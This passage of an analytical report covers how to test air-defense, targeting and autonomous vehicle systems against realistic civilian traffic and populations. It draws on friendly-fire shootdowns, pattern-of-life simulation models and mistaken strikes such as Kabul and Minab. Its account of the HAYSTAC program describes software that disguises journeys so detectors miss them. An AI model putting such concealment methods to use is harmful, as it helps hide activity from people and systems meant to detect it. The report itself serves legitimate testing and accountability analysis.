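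The auditors also found that ducting had helped a cruiser track two low-flying targets in April 1984, a fact the Navy's test report did not mention. Four years later, the same effect may have caused the Vincennes to receive its false F-14 code. And the auditors found that simulated Aegis engagements at a land site in New Jersey had not predicted how well the system would hit targets at sea.

These criticisms mostly concern how easy the enemy was to defeat in the tests. They don't establish whether any Aegis test included airliners, and officials removed many classified passages before publication.

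### Patriot in Iraq

Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on a mission over Iraq in April, killing three crew members. Patriot misclassified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. A British board of inquiry found that the Tornado's IFF had probably failed and that Patriot's criteria for recognizing anti-radiation missiles were too broad, because they covered missiles from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have.

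The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the defense against ballistic missiles a substantial success, but found that the system's software, displays and operating rules were poorly suited to Iraq. Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army had trained operators to trust it, which made sense for heavy missile attacks. In Iraq, however, friendly aircraft flew more than 4,000 sorties for every missile Patriot engaged. Batteries also received so little information from other systems that each could be "very much alone."

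This suggests an inexpensive test in which engineers feed the software the tracks of thousands of friendly fighters, some with dead transponders, and count how many it labels as missiles. They can do the same with real Patriot equipment connected to a simulator. They would need a great many tracks because, with about 60 batteries watching those 41,000 flights, even a very rare error could occur.

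But better tests alone would not have fixed the IFF problem, because training exercises had already revealed it. The board noted that Mode 4 had performed poorly in many of these exercises, and it was puzzled that nobody had gathered enough support to repair it.

### Tehran, the Red Sea and Kuwait

In the early hours of January 8, 2020, Iran fired missiles at US forces in Iraq and braced for retaliation, but airliners kept leaving Tehran. An Iranian air-defense unit shot down one of them, Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing 176 people. The plane had taken off nearly an hour late and was climbing on a normal departure route.

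Iran's official accident report of 2021 says the unit had moved without realigning its equipment, so its bearings were off by more than 100 degrees. The operator therefore mistook the Boeing for a threat flying toward Tehran. He tried to report it, but the message did not get through, and he fired without the permission he needed. Canada, many of whose citizens died, called the report incomplete.

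If that account is right, a test with realistic traffic alone would not have revealed the problem, because a properly aligned radar would have shown an airliner leaving an airport. The test would have had to combine ordinary departures with a misaligned radar and a failed radio link.

The American case from December 2024 has a much fuller public record. The cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18s that were returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman after a mission against the Houthis in Yemen. One missile destroyed a jet, whose crew ejected, and the other passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target. The Gettysburg's crew had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles.

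Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes how this happened. Link 16, the data network that connects ships and aircraft, had been failing for weeks and had gone down for about three hours that evening. The IFF system had faults that the strike group had largely not addressed. Commanders had switched some strike aircraft to hunting drones, which surprised the Gettysburg's captain. His crew believed that every friendly aircraft had landed and labeled the two jets "unknown."

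A scenario in which the planned number of jets landed on schedule would have missed most of this. Testers would have had to change the flight plan during the night, disable some of the IFF without telling the crew, and have the last jets return when a cruise missile attack was plausible. The ships had hardly practiced together even under normal conditions. They were apart for nearly 60 percent of their time at sea, and U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists too little integrated training among the causes.

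Another case came on March 2, 2026, the third day of the war with Iran, when Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15Es. All six crew members survived. In *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, blamed "Kuwaiti air defenses" that were facing Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones at the time. Congressional Research Service data still counted the jets as friendly-fire losses in September, according to *Três F-15E dos EUA foram destruídos por fogo amigo* (Valduga, 2026).

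Another aircraft, a Kuwaiti F/A-18, probably shot down the US F-15Es. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* cites unnamed sources for this. So does a *Wall Street Journal* story, which NDTV's *US F-15 Fighters Shot Down By Kuwaiti F-18 That Launched 3 Missiles* summarizes. In the *Journal*'s account, one pilot fired three missiles while drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace. NDTV could not establish whether the F-15Es had their IFF on. Testers can recreate friendly fighters crossing a mixed raid, but these accounts don't show what the pilot thought he was shooting at.

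### Filling a simulated sky

Testers can get background traffic by replaying recorded flights or by having software generate new ones. Recordings from radars or transponders include realistic irregularities, such as aircraft that leave late, drift from the centerline or detour around thunderstorms. But a log made only from transponder signals omits aircraft that were not transmitting, which are the kind that confuse air-defense crews.

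Recorded aircraft also cannot react. If a crew in a simulator challenges a replayed British Airways flight, it will continue to Dubai as recorded. A real British Airways flight turned when it was challenged and nearly caused a collision. Generated aircraft can answer, turn or ignore the call, but somebody has to decide how often pilots do each.

Software that generates air traffic needs data on routes, timetables and aircraft performance, and the traffic it produces tends to be too regular. If every simulated airliner leaves on time and follows the exact center of its airway, crews will learn to expect this of airliners, the assumption that misled the captain of the Vincennes. Testers can measure delays and distances from the centerline in recordings of real traffic and apply them to the generated flights. They can also alter a recording, for example by holding one flight on the ground for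 half an hour or switching off its transponder.

Testers need to specify whether transponders fail independently or together, as well as how often they fail. Suppose 100 aircraft return each night and testers want 2 percent of them to be silent. If the software silences each aircraft independently, about two will be silent on a typical night, and at least one will be silent on about 87 percent of nights. The software could also silence all 100 on one night in 50, as if the ship's own IFF equipment had broken. The average is the same, but a crew that copes well with two silent friendly aircraft may do badly when all of them are silent, especially if nobody has told the crew that the equipment is broken.

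Damaged aircraft combine several of these problems. An electrical fault may disable both the radio and the transponder, and a failed engine may force the pilot to fly low and take the shortest way home instead of the agreed corridor. A damaged aircraft may therefore fly straight toward the battery at an unusual height, without sending any signals. A simulator can easily include such a flight, but a live test would have to fake the damage and could not safely fire at the aircraft.

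Designers of a dense-raid test have to decide how the friendly and enemy aircraft overlap. If fifty drones come from the north while ten friendly jets land in the south, the screen is crowded but the crew can easily tell the two groups apart. If the jets return through the drones, the crew has to distinguish them while some of the tracks are merging.

Peacetime recordings are a poor guide to where airliners will fly during a war. Suppose 240 flights a day are spread equally over 12 routes, so each route carries 20. If a war closes eight routes and airlines cancel half their flights, the remaining four routes will carry 30 each. Although total traffic has fallen, 50% more flights will pass a battery beside an open route. Some of them will be new to that route because their usual routes have closed. There may also be unscheduled evacuation flights, and a reopened airport may release a day's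 delayed departures within a few hours.

However, airliners sometimes keep flying near a conflict. Crowe complained that few airlines had rerouted around the Gulf in 1988, and flights were leaving Tehran on the morning of the 2020 shootdown. In both places, a peacetime recording might have represented the airliners fairly well, but it would have lacked the fighters, the gunboats and the expectation of attack that made an airliner look dangerous. Testers need several versions of the same airspace, including one with normal traffic and one with most routes closed.

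### Can procedures carry the risk?

Many officers would answer that no simulator can include every unusual flight, and that armed forces should rely on procedures instead. They can close airspace, set aside corridors for returning aircraft, challenge unknown aircraft by radio and require a person to approve each shot. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors and giving Patriot's operators more control. Crowe put most of the blame for the loss of Flight 655 on Iran, for letting the airliner take off toward a gun battle. Such procedures are cheap compared with a new simulator, and they can protect aircraft from faults no tester has thought of.

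Human judgment prevented some shots. The Vincennes's captain held his fire when the aircraft was 20 miles away, although his air-defense adviser wanted to shoot, and the Gettysburg targeted a third F/A-18 without firing at it. Nobody has counted the other aircraft that procedures have saved, because investigators start work only after a shootdown.

Yet people approved the shots on both the Vincennes and the Gettysburg. The Vincennes's crew broadcast repeated warnings on emergency frequencies and got no reply. The captain asked his superior for permission to engage and received it, but he had told the superior that the aircraft was an F-14, so both approvals rested on the same mistake. Near Tehran, the operator fired without approval. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that investigators called the Gettysburg captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" and faulted the crew for relying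 too much on information from the ship's technology. The strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to stop for nearly five minutes after the first report of firing.

Safeguards that tend to fail together protect far less than they seem to. Suppose a returning jet is in danger only if its IFF, the data link and the crew's own check all fail. If each fails once in 100 flights and the failures are independent, all three will fail together once in a million flights. If an IFF failure leaves each of the other two with a 50 percent chance of failing, perhaps because the crew trusts equipment that has the same fault, all three will fail together once in 400 flights.

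The argument for procedures is therefore also a reason to include them in the test. Testers can run the same traffic with every safeguard working, then without the data link, then with a headquarters that doesn't answer. They can record how often the crew fires at friendly aircraft and how long it takes to stop after someone reports a mistake. As with the dummy gun positions, they also have to count missed attackers, because otherwise a crew that never fired would score best.

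A crew that knows the test is about airliners will look for one in every track. The Navy medical officers who studied the Vincennes suggested that its operator misread his data because he was already convinced an F-14 was coming. To reproduce that state of mind, testers would need long watches with credible warnings and genuine attacks. A late airliner should appear only occasionally, and the crew should not be told to expect it.

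## Mobility data and simulated populations

Airliners broadcast their positions, so testers can use recordings to fill a simulated sky. Village residents leave a much thinner record of their movements, so a test team that wants a crowded street has to simulate people or hire them, which is expensive. Beam (2018), in *Civilians on the Battlefield*, recalls helping to design a large exercise in Eastern Europe in 2015. One participating country wanted many civilians in it, partly because of the refugee crisis in the Balkans, but the units taking part would not supply the people or the money. The designers replaced the civilians with a series of scripted events.

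The software alternative is a *pattern-of-life model*, which generates the daily movements and activities of a simulated population. Developers have mostly written such models to train soldiers or to test programs for detecting unusual movement. A simulated village for testing an autonomous vehicle would need similar residents.

### From timetables to residents with needs

The simplest simulated residents follow a timetable. *Representing simulated patterns of life using standards-based, discoverable specifications* (Nash, Cox and Cross, 2016) proposes a standard format for these timetables. For each group in the population, the modeler enters the proportions of men and women, the age distribution and a list of activities. Each activity has a start time, a duration, a frequency and a type of building, and the simulation picks the specific building. If nobody knows where people live, a random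 process places them on the map in clusters, because real people tend to live near one another.

Nash and colleagues say that data on local behavior are scarce and often incomplete, so they also show how to stretch old data. In their example, attendance at a village's weekly gathering sometimes rises, and the rise seems to coincide with trouble. Suppose that residents' arrival times follow a normal distribution, with an average of $\mu$ minutes after the start and a standard deviation of $\sigma$, and that the gathering lasts $L$ minutes. Anyone who arrives before the end has attended, so the attendance rate is

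$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{L-\mu}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The method raises $P$ and leaves $\mu$ alone, so $\sigma$ has to shrink. If the gathering lasts 60 minutes and people arrive 20 minutes late on average, with a standard deviation of 40 minutes, 84 percent attend. Raising that to 93 percent cuts the standard deviation to about 27 minutes. The model gets its bigger crowd by making everybody more punctual. Real villagers might come because somebody had threatened them or was giving away flour, and a vehicle watching the road would see something quite different.

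US Joint Forces Command, which had run Millennium Challenge, used simulated civilians on a large scale in Urban Resolve, a series of experiments between 2003 and 2007. *Large Scale Pattern of Life Simulation for Real-Time Applications* (Giannias, Harris and colleagues, 2022) summarizes the experiments, which simulated Jakarta with more than a million buildings, 120,000 civilians and 1,100 enemy fighters hiding among them. Human operators used about 250 aircraft, ground sensors and other assets to try to find the fighters. The simulation ran on more than 300 computing nodes at two supercomputing centers.

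Giannias and colleagues say that the civilians behaved in a culturally accurate manner, but they cite no comparison with the people of Jakarta. The size and makeup of the population give some reason for doubt. There were at least eight buildings for every civilian, and roughly one person in 110 was an enemy fighter. Streets that empty would have made the fighters easier to pick out than in the real city, even if each civilian behaved realistically.

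Giannias and colleagues built their own simulated populations for London and Estonia. For London, they started with the 2011 census, which divides the city into 983 areas of about 8,300 people each. Their software created the right number of people of each age and sex in every area, grouped them into households, and assigned homes and workplaces at random from lists of real addresses. The census doesn't record where people go on a particular morning, so the team wrote rules for their movements. Under these rules, a simulated pedestrian appears when it is time to leave for work and disappears on arrival.

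The Estonian version added paramilitary forces. Pedestrians could walk around military vehicles, but the team had not settled how a military vehicle should respond to pedestrians in its way, which is an important gap for a ground vehicle. The team was unsure whether the vehicle should keep going and expect a few people to move aside.

Other modelers give residents reasons for moving. Emory University's *Patterns of Life Simulation* uses the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Its residents first look after food, sleep and shelter, then a job and enough income to cover the rent, and only then friendship. A resident at a café with no friends present has a slight chance of befriending a stranger there, and a slightly better one if the stranger is a friend of a friend. Friendships weaken when people stop meeting. Travel patterns emerge from these needs and friendships rather than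 from a preset timetable. Its example of an upheaval is a roommate moving out. *Patterns of Life Simulation* justifies the residents' behavior with psychological and social theories, not with a match to recorded movements.

PsychSim, from the University of Southern California, adds beliefs and loyalties. Pynadath, Jalal-Kamali and Merchant (2022), in *Autonomous Generation of Intelligent Patterns of Life*, describe civilians with levels of health, wealth, hunger and comfort, and an attitude toward each armed force. If soldiers break a water main, residents who suffer for it think worse of the soldiers. A resident who knows about a bomb in the market stays away, and one who hasn't heard goes shopping as usual. The software works out which action each resident expects to be most rewarding and compresses the answer into a short rule. For one resident, the first condition for going to work amounts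 to

$$c + 15.75h + 13.0875g - 4w + 7.875r < 62$$

where $c$ is comfort, $h$ health, $g$ hunger, $w$ wealth and $r$ the danger at work. Suppose his comfort, health and wealth are all 2, his hunger is 1 and the danger at home is 1. He then goes to work as long as the danger there is below about 3, and goes out to eat if it is higher. Danger at the place where he eats appears nowhere in his rule, and better health makes him less willing to work.

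Pynadath and colleagues say the effects of actions need to be only roughly accurate, since they are there to give residents sensible incentives. That is reasonable for a training backdrop. They ran 1,000 residents in real time. For an earlier training game, researchers built software players from records of human players and ran many more games to check whether the game rewarded the right lessons. They found that some strategies that went against the lessons still did well. Another project chose the PsychSim model that best fitted people's observed responses to a disaster scenario. The pattern-of-life paper reports no comparison between its residents' movements and those of real people.

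### Scoring a simulated resident

*What is a Good Pattern of Life Model?* (Silverman, Bharathy and Weyer, 2018) distinguishes first-generation agents, simulated residents who follow timetables and fixed rules, from second-generation agents, who make their own decisions. First-generation agents can look convincing from a distance, but a trainee who follows one around a corner may find it standing still, waiting to rejoin the crowd. One early program for simulating city traffic was called ClutterSim.

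Silverman and colleagues propose a score with one point for each capability in this grid:

| | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily life | Follows a clock and finds its own way | Has simple rules for one kind of problem, such as errands or crowds | Changes its plans as needs and events change |
| Social ties | Reacts to whoever is nearby | Belongs to one network | Belongs to several, such as family, work and religion |
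| Thinking | Expresses reactions that the software hands it | Has a few rules for reacting within one network | Judges events by its own values |

They call an agent good if it scores six or more. Their second-generation agents score five, and their first-generation agents score three. Giannias and colleagues gave their Londoners a score of two or three.

The grid is a useful checklist for buyers. For example, they can ask whether simulated residents will notice that a neighbor has been shot, since some elaborate agents don't. But the grid measures only what an agent can do. An agent could score all nine points and still go to the wrong places at the wrong times for the wrong reasons.

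Accuracy needs outside data. Bos, Greenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Sociocultural Modeling in the Social Identity Look-Ahead Simulation*, separate three steps. *Grounding* takes starting values from the real world, *calibration* adjusts the parts until they work together sensibly, and *verification* compares the output with external data. They call a prediction weak if the data resemble those used in grounding and strong if the model faces a different dataset. (This is closer to what the Pentagon calls validation.)

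The researchers' own model contained 3,300 simulated Nigerians, each copied from a respondent to a 2001 survey, and simulated how ethnic, religious and political loyalties spread in a conflict. The researchers hid each person's party and had the model predict it. The model was right 72 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for an ordinary statistical regression. This was a weak test of prediction because they had built the model from the same respondents, but it is still more than most pattern-of-life projects have done. A test team should ask for the same comparison, because a complicated simulated population that predicts less accurately than a simple formula does not justify the extra computing.

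DARPA gave StateSim, Silverman and colleagues' system, a harder test, using coups, rebellions and episodes of repression in several Asian countries, quarter by quarter from 2006 to 2008. It caught 88 percent of the events, and 64 percent of its alarms were correct. Those results are respectable for national politics, but they are very little evidence that a simulation can predict local movements, such as which street a family will take to the well.

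The same technology ran Metis, an Army training game set in a northern Afghan province with up to 100,000 civilians. About 100 leaders and lieutenants made their own decisions, and everybody else followed scripts. A partner company installed the game at ten Army sites, and the reports were favorable. Silverman and colleagues consider this equivalent to repeating an experiment ten times, but they had no money for controlled experiments and were not allowed to visit the sites. The reports seem to show that instructors liked the game, not that its characters behave like real Afghans. The Army also required Metis to fix the size of each group, so a civilian whose house was destroyed could not join the insurgents.

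### Whose movements the data record

Phones, taxis and surveys record what real people did, so modelers can fit a population to them instead of to theory. Stanford, He and colleagues (2024), in *NUMOSIM*, review the public datasets. Together with Geolife, which *IBAD* (2026), a paper on detecting unusual behavior, uses, they include:

| Dataset | Whose movements | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| YJMob100K | 100,000 people in Yahoo Japan phone data, for 75 days | Exact places and times, details of the places visited, personal characteristics |
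| Foursquare | Users who checked in at places in New York and Tokyo, April 2012 to February 2013 | The rest of each day |
| Geolife | People carrying GPS devices, mostly in Beijing, 2007 to 2012 | Labels for what they were doing |
| Porto taxis | 441 taxis, for a year | Complete days, and most of the city's residents |
| Rome taxis | 320 taxis, for 30 days | The same |

None of these places was at war. The privacy measures also remove much of the detail a vehicle test needs. Yahoo Japan's data place each phone in a grid square and a time slot. If a square were 500 meters wide, the whole test village might fit inside one, and nobody could tell whether a man had crossed the bridge.

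Phone data leave out people without phones. Suppose 600 of the village's 1,000 residents carry phones. If 70 percent of them go to the market one day, but only 20 percent of the others do, the phone data would show 70 percent attendance, although only 50 percent of all residents went. Modelers can give more weight to phone owners who resemble the missing residents in age and sex. This works only if residents without phones move like phone owners of the same age and sex. It also requires the phone owners' ages, which the privacy rules may have removed from the data.

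War can change how phone data misrepresents a population. If 600 of 1,000 residents have one phone each, and 300 of those owners flee while everyone else stays, half the phones leave but only 30 percent of the people do. If a shell knocks out the cell tower, every phone disappears from the data even though nobody has moved.

Stanford and colleagues, at the company Novateur and the University of California, instead trained a model on 180,000 samples from the 2017 US national household travel survey. Given a person's household and characteristics, the model produces a sequence of activities, such as home until 8:30 and work from 9 to 5. The software then chooses a suitable building for each activity and sends the person there along real roads at the speed limit. The resulting dataset, NUMOSIM, covers eight weeks in the lives of 200,000 simulated people in Los Angeles.

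To check the activity model, its developers compare simulated and real distributions of things like start times, durations and the number of activities per day, using the *Jensen–Shannon divergence*:

$$JSD(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the real and simulated shares in category $i$, and $m_i$ is their average. The result is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose that in peacetime 60 percent of the village's outings start in the morning, 30 percent in the afternoon and 10 percent in the evening, and that morning shelling changes these shares to 30, 30 and 40 percent. The divergence between peace and war is then about 0.11. A simulation within 0.01 of the village's peacetime data would be a good match for peacetime, but the war would introduce a much larger error.

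A simulation can also have a low divergence and still be wrong about individuals. Suppose the families by the bridge fetch water at dawn and those on the hill fetch it at dusk. A simulation that swaps these times will still match the overall distribution, but a vehicle parked at the simulated bridge will meet nobody at dawn, when families would really be there.

Moving a model to a new place adds further error. NUMOSIM already applies a national survey to one city, with help from published figures on Los Angeles commutes and travel distances. Stanford and colleagues planned to add Cairo next. Friday is a day off for most people in Cairo, so a simulated population based on American schedules would commute to work when most real residents were at home or at prayers. That mistake is easy to find and fix, but others, such as wrong assumptions about who may walk alone after dark, take local knowledge.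 Testers can estimate the added error by fitting the model to one city, using it to predict another, and comparing its errors with those of a model fitted to the second city's own data. A tester simulating a village with no data should assume that the move adds at least as much error there.

### Hiding abnormal movement in an invented city

These gaps give modelers a strong case for simulating the whole city. The residents aren't real, so recording them doesn't violate anyone's privacy. Emory University's software can record hundreds of thousands of simulated people for years, while real datasets are small or patchy. Modelers also know the truth about every simulated resident. In a real city, as Stanford and colleagues point out, labeling every abnormal movement correctly is nearly impossible, so nobody can count how many a detection program missed.

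IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, based a program on this last advantage. IARPA's *Finding a Needle with HAYSTAC* (2022) explains the design, and ODNI's *IARPA Kicks Off New Research Program to Detect Changes in Movement Patterns* (2023) announced the launch. Contractors simulate a city's ordinary traffic. Some teams then insert particular activities and try to make them look normal, while others try to find them. The organizers know which activities were inserted and score the teams.

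*Geospatial Trajectory Generation via Efficient Abduction* (2024) describes software that can disguise a journey. It learns rules about a person's habits from past movements. Given a start, a destination and the times at each, it looks for the route least abnormal for that person. The early government tests were fairly undemanding. *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification* (2023) reports that each generated journey in them used a single mode of transport.

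According to IARPA's *HAYSTAC* (2025), the program aims for detection systems that identify 80 percent of anomalous activity and for generated normal activity that is only 10 percent detectable. The sheet reports no scores against these targets.

Even if the teams met both targets, they would have shown only that one part of a simulation can fool programs trained on another part. That is a fair test of the detection methods, but it is not evidence that the background resembles a real city, because the test never compares the two. A closer test of realism would mix simulated journeys with recorded ones and have a detection program, or a resident, try to separate them. If neither did better than chance, the simulation would have matched whatever the recordings contain.

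The inserted anomalies may be unrealistic too. NUMOSIM has one-time anomalies, such as leaving a place unexpectedly, and recurring ones, such as visiting a new place every weekend. A man who visits a new café every Saturday is unusual by this definition, but his behavior is not much like that of a man who has stopped sleeping at home because soldiers are looking for him. *IBAD* argues that NUMOSIM's anomalies do not capture genuine shifts in behavior, and makes its own test cases by splicing. *Urban Anomalies* (2024) offers more variety than NUMOSIM. It adapts a pattern-of-life simulation to produce more than 100 settings with different kinds and intensities of abnormal behavior, though it covers where people go and not how they get there.

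### A population at war

The main objection to all these models is that they describe ordinary days. IARPA itself says that in periods of unrest people put health and basic needs ahead of work and recreation. A detection program that has learned normal movement will then treat their changed routines as abnormal. Suppose a village has 2,000 residents and 20 gunmen, and the program flags 80 percent of the gunmen and 1 percent of residents who keep to their routines. In peacetime it flags 16 gunmen and 20 residents, so 44 percent of its alerts are correct. If fighting disrupts the routines of 600 residents and the program flags 80 percent of those as well, it flags 494 residents, and only about 3 percent of its alerts are correct. Nash and colleagues suggest that analysts infer intent from departures from the baseline, which would endanger the residents of this village.

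Modelers can argue that simulated residents driven by needs should adapt to war better than those following fixed timetables. The people in Emory University's simulation already put food and rent before friendship, so if a modeler closed the shops and stopped wages, the cafés should empty without a rule about war. This is the best argument for the more elaborate models, because they can at least produce behavior outside their starting data. Only wartime data can show whether they empty the right streets by the right amount.

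Some simulated populations cannot flee, which is the most important civilian behavior in wartime. PsychSim's civilians can go to work, eat, go home or pass information to one of the forces, but they cannot leave town. Everybody in NUMOSIM stays inside the map for all eight weeks. Its 16 activity types include exercise and eating out but not taking shelter, so a family hiding in a neighbor's cellar would have to be labeled "Visit" or "SomethingElse."

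Beam found plenty of studies of refugees and of civilians who join insurgencies, but only one large study of other civilian behavior under wartime violence, a 2006 analysis of Londoners during the German air raids. It concluded that morale helped people respond sensibly, while panic led to irrational behavior and worse casualties, and that panic depended on the type and intensity of the violence. The study can give modelers a general idea of how civilians behave, but Beam notes that it offers no way to validate a model.

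According to Beam's refugee research, low to moderate violence discourages people from leaving, while heavier violence encourages it. Suppose 10 families a month normally move out of a village, but only 5 do after the first few shells. A modeler who extended that trend would predict that nobody leaves under heavy bombardment, when in fact many families might. Any simulated population for a vehicle test should at least reproduce this reversal.

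Older migration models leave out violence. In the *gravity model*, more people move between two places if the places are large and close together, so refugees would head for the nearest big city even if it was being shelled. Cerri, Laster and colleagues (2017), in *Simulation of Non-Combatant Population Movement in the Battlespace*, say that the political, economic and social conditions affecting noncombatants are not modeled well enough. They combined an Army simulation of those conditions with a model of when people decide to leave, and used it in a wargame. The red force attacked the power grid and water supply and spread false stories. Simulated refugees then blocked the roads and delayed a much larger blue force. Because the country and the war were imaginary, the result doesn't show how likely such a delay is. But it suggests that testers should let the red force try to move the residents,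 for example by having a militia start a rumor about a gas leak to stop the vehicle.

Events well short of war, such as elections, can also quickly make a model outdated. Bos and colleagues reproduce surveys that asked Nigerians which group they identified with most strongly. The share naming their ethnic group dropped sharply in 2001 and rose again in 2003. A political scientist who worked with them suspects that the elections of 1999 and 2003 had strengthened ethnic identification. The researchers based their simulated Nigerians on the 2001 survey, taken between those elections, and then put them through a simulated election.

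The earlier changed-mix calculation needs each behavior's share of wartime encounters. To test whether a population model can supply those shares, testers need a place with records from both before and during a war. They would fit the model to the months before the fighting and have it predict the first weeks of the war before looking at what people did. They would then compare its accuracy with that of a simple baseline, which assumes that everybody carries on as they did the month before. If the model can't beat that baseline, the team would do better to skip it and run the vehicle through several villages, including one with ordinary streets, one where most people stay indoors, and one where everybody is on the road.

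## Civilians mistaken for fighters

A test can be too easy if none of the simulated civilians does anything a fighter might do, even when the number of residents on the street is realistic for the time of day. Investigators of mistaken strikes have recorded what civilians were doing, or where they were, when American forces took them for the enemy.

### A convoy before dawn and a white Corolla

On February 21, 2010, three vehicles carrying more than two dozen Afghan civilians drove through Uruzgan province before dawn. An American special forces team was operating in the area, and intercepted communications suggested that Taliban fighters were gathering to attack it. A drone crew in Nevada followed the vehicles for more than three hours while analysts in Florida watched the same video. Helicopters then fired on the convoy. The Americans counted 15 or 16 dead, and village elders counted 23.

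The passengers were traveling together for safety, but the observers thought they looked like a unit on the move and took flashing headlights for signals. When the passengers got out and prayed, a member of the drone crew took it as a sign that they were Taliban. When the vehicles turned away from the special forces team, observers suspected a flanking maneuver, and by then little the convoy could have done would have looked innocent to them.

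The analysts in Florida reported possible children. The drone crew doubted this, and the ground commander heard about adolescents instead. Nobody had established who the passengers were or why they were on the road. Major General Timothy McHale, who investigated for the military, blamed the drone crew's "inaccurate and unprofessional" reporting and poorly functioning command posts. His published findings do not list software as a cause of the error.

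In Kabul on August 29, 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at the airport, US forces were looking for a white Toyota Corolla that they expected Islamic State to use in another attack. They followed one for about eight hours. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. He picked up colleagues and a computer bag, stopped at a building that analysts had linked to Islamic State, and loaded containers of water that observers mistook for explosives. When he pulled into his family's courtyard, a drone strike killed him and nine others, seven of them children.

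Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, reviewed the strike and blamed mistakes in carrying it out, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for what one already believes. Video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, though Said thought this was easy to miss in real time. He recommended placing someone with the strike team to question its conclusions. As in Uruzgan, the published findings don't list software as a cause.

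Both groups of observers watched for a long time, but longer surveillance makes an innocent man look worse unless observers also give weight to the uneventful hours. An ordinary driver who does something suspicious-looking in one hour out of ten has a 57 percent chance of doing so at least once in eight hours. A test made of 30-second clips would not show this effect, so some of the village vehicle's trials should last all day.

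### The school at Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility, although the head of US Central Command told Congress that the attack "correlated" with an American strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). The Pentagon has not published its investigation, and officials intend to withhold it until after the November elections at the earliest, according to a Bloomberg story in The Straits Times, *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Much of the public account of the causes therefore comes from unnamed officials involved in the inquiry, who spoke to reporters for the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed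 an Iranian school* (2026).

The Minab school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images show that walls and separate entrances divided it from the base by about 2017, and a 2018 image shows painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings. About 260 pupils were present on the Saturday morning of the strike, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026). American target records still listed the building as a Guard facility.

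One analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and logged remarks about them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. It is unclear whether anyone used the optional procedure for checking the intelligence behind a target.

The United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran found that the US had relied on inadequately verified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission found no sign of military use and concluded that the US had acted recklessly. Public accounts don't explain how the intelligence about a commander relates to the outdated classification. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) notes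 that the mission also cites civil society groups that considered verification failures, including outdated intelligence, the most likely explanation.

Software played a larger part in this case than in the other two, but its role is disputed. Maven, Palantir's system for combining intelligence and coordinating operations, held the site under its old label and included it among the recommended targets for the first day. The officials told reporters that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven's AI and expected it to flag stale information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026) reports that an early internal inquiry called the mistake a human error. Maven also included Anthropic's language model Claude, but the Asser Institute,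 citing the *New York Times*, says that this strike did not necessarily involve Claude. No public finding establishes that a model misclassified an image of the school as a base before the strike. How models classify images of Minab in researchers' tests is a separate question.

Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that AI spread an old error faster and left people less time to catch it. According to the officials, Maven cut the preparation of target lists from hours to minutes, which gives this argument some support. But the record had already been wrong for years, so more time on the eve of war would have helped only if someone had used it to check a recent image. A former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst, cited by Woodcock and Dorsey, alleges that the agency required reviews of developed targets every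 three to five years and fell far behind.

For testers, Minab is more like the misaligned radar near Tehran than the convoy. A realistic simulation of children in a playground would not have exposed the error, because it was in the file. To catch this kind of error, testers would have to give the system an outdated record and a new image that contradicts it, then see which one determines the recommendation. They should also include the system's users in the test and ask them beforehand which mistakes they expect the software to catch.

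The sources disagree on the death toll. According to *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026), Minab's prosecutor gave a final toll in early April of 156 dead: 120 students, 26 teachers, seven parents, a teacher's unborn child, a bus driver and a clinic technician. Bloomberg reports more than 150 dead, including at least 123 children, and Woodcock and Dorsey report at least 157 dead and 95 wounded.

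Some earlier figures were higher. According to Stewart and Ali's *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150*, Iran's ambassador in Geneva said 150 students had died. Iranian officials claimed between 168 and 180 dead in all, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026), which also quotes a journalist who doubted those claims. The Asser Institute reported at least 175 dead, and Völkerrechtsblog reported at least 165 dead schoolgirls. The last figure conflicts with the prosecutor's list, on which 73 of the 120 students are boys.

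### How often misidentification is the cause

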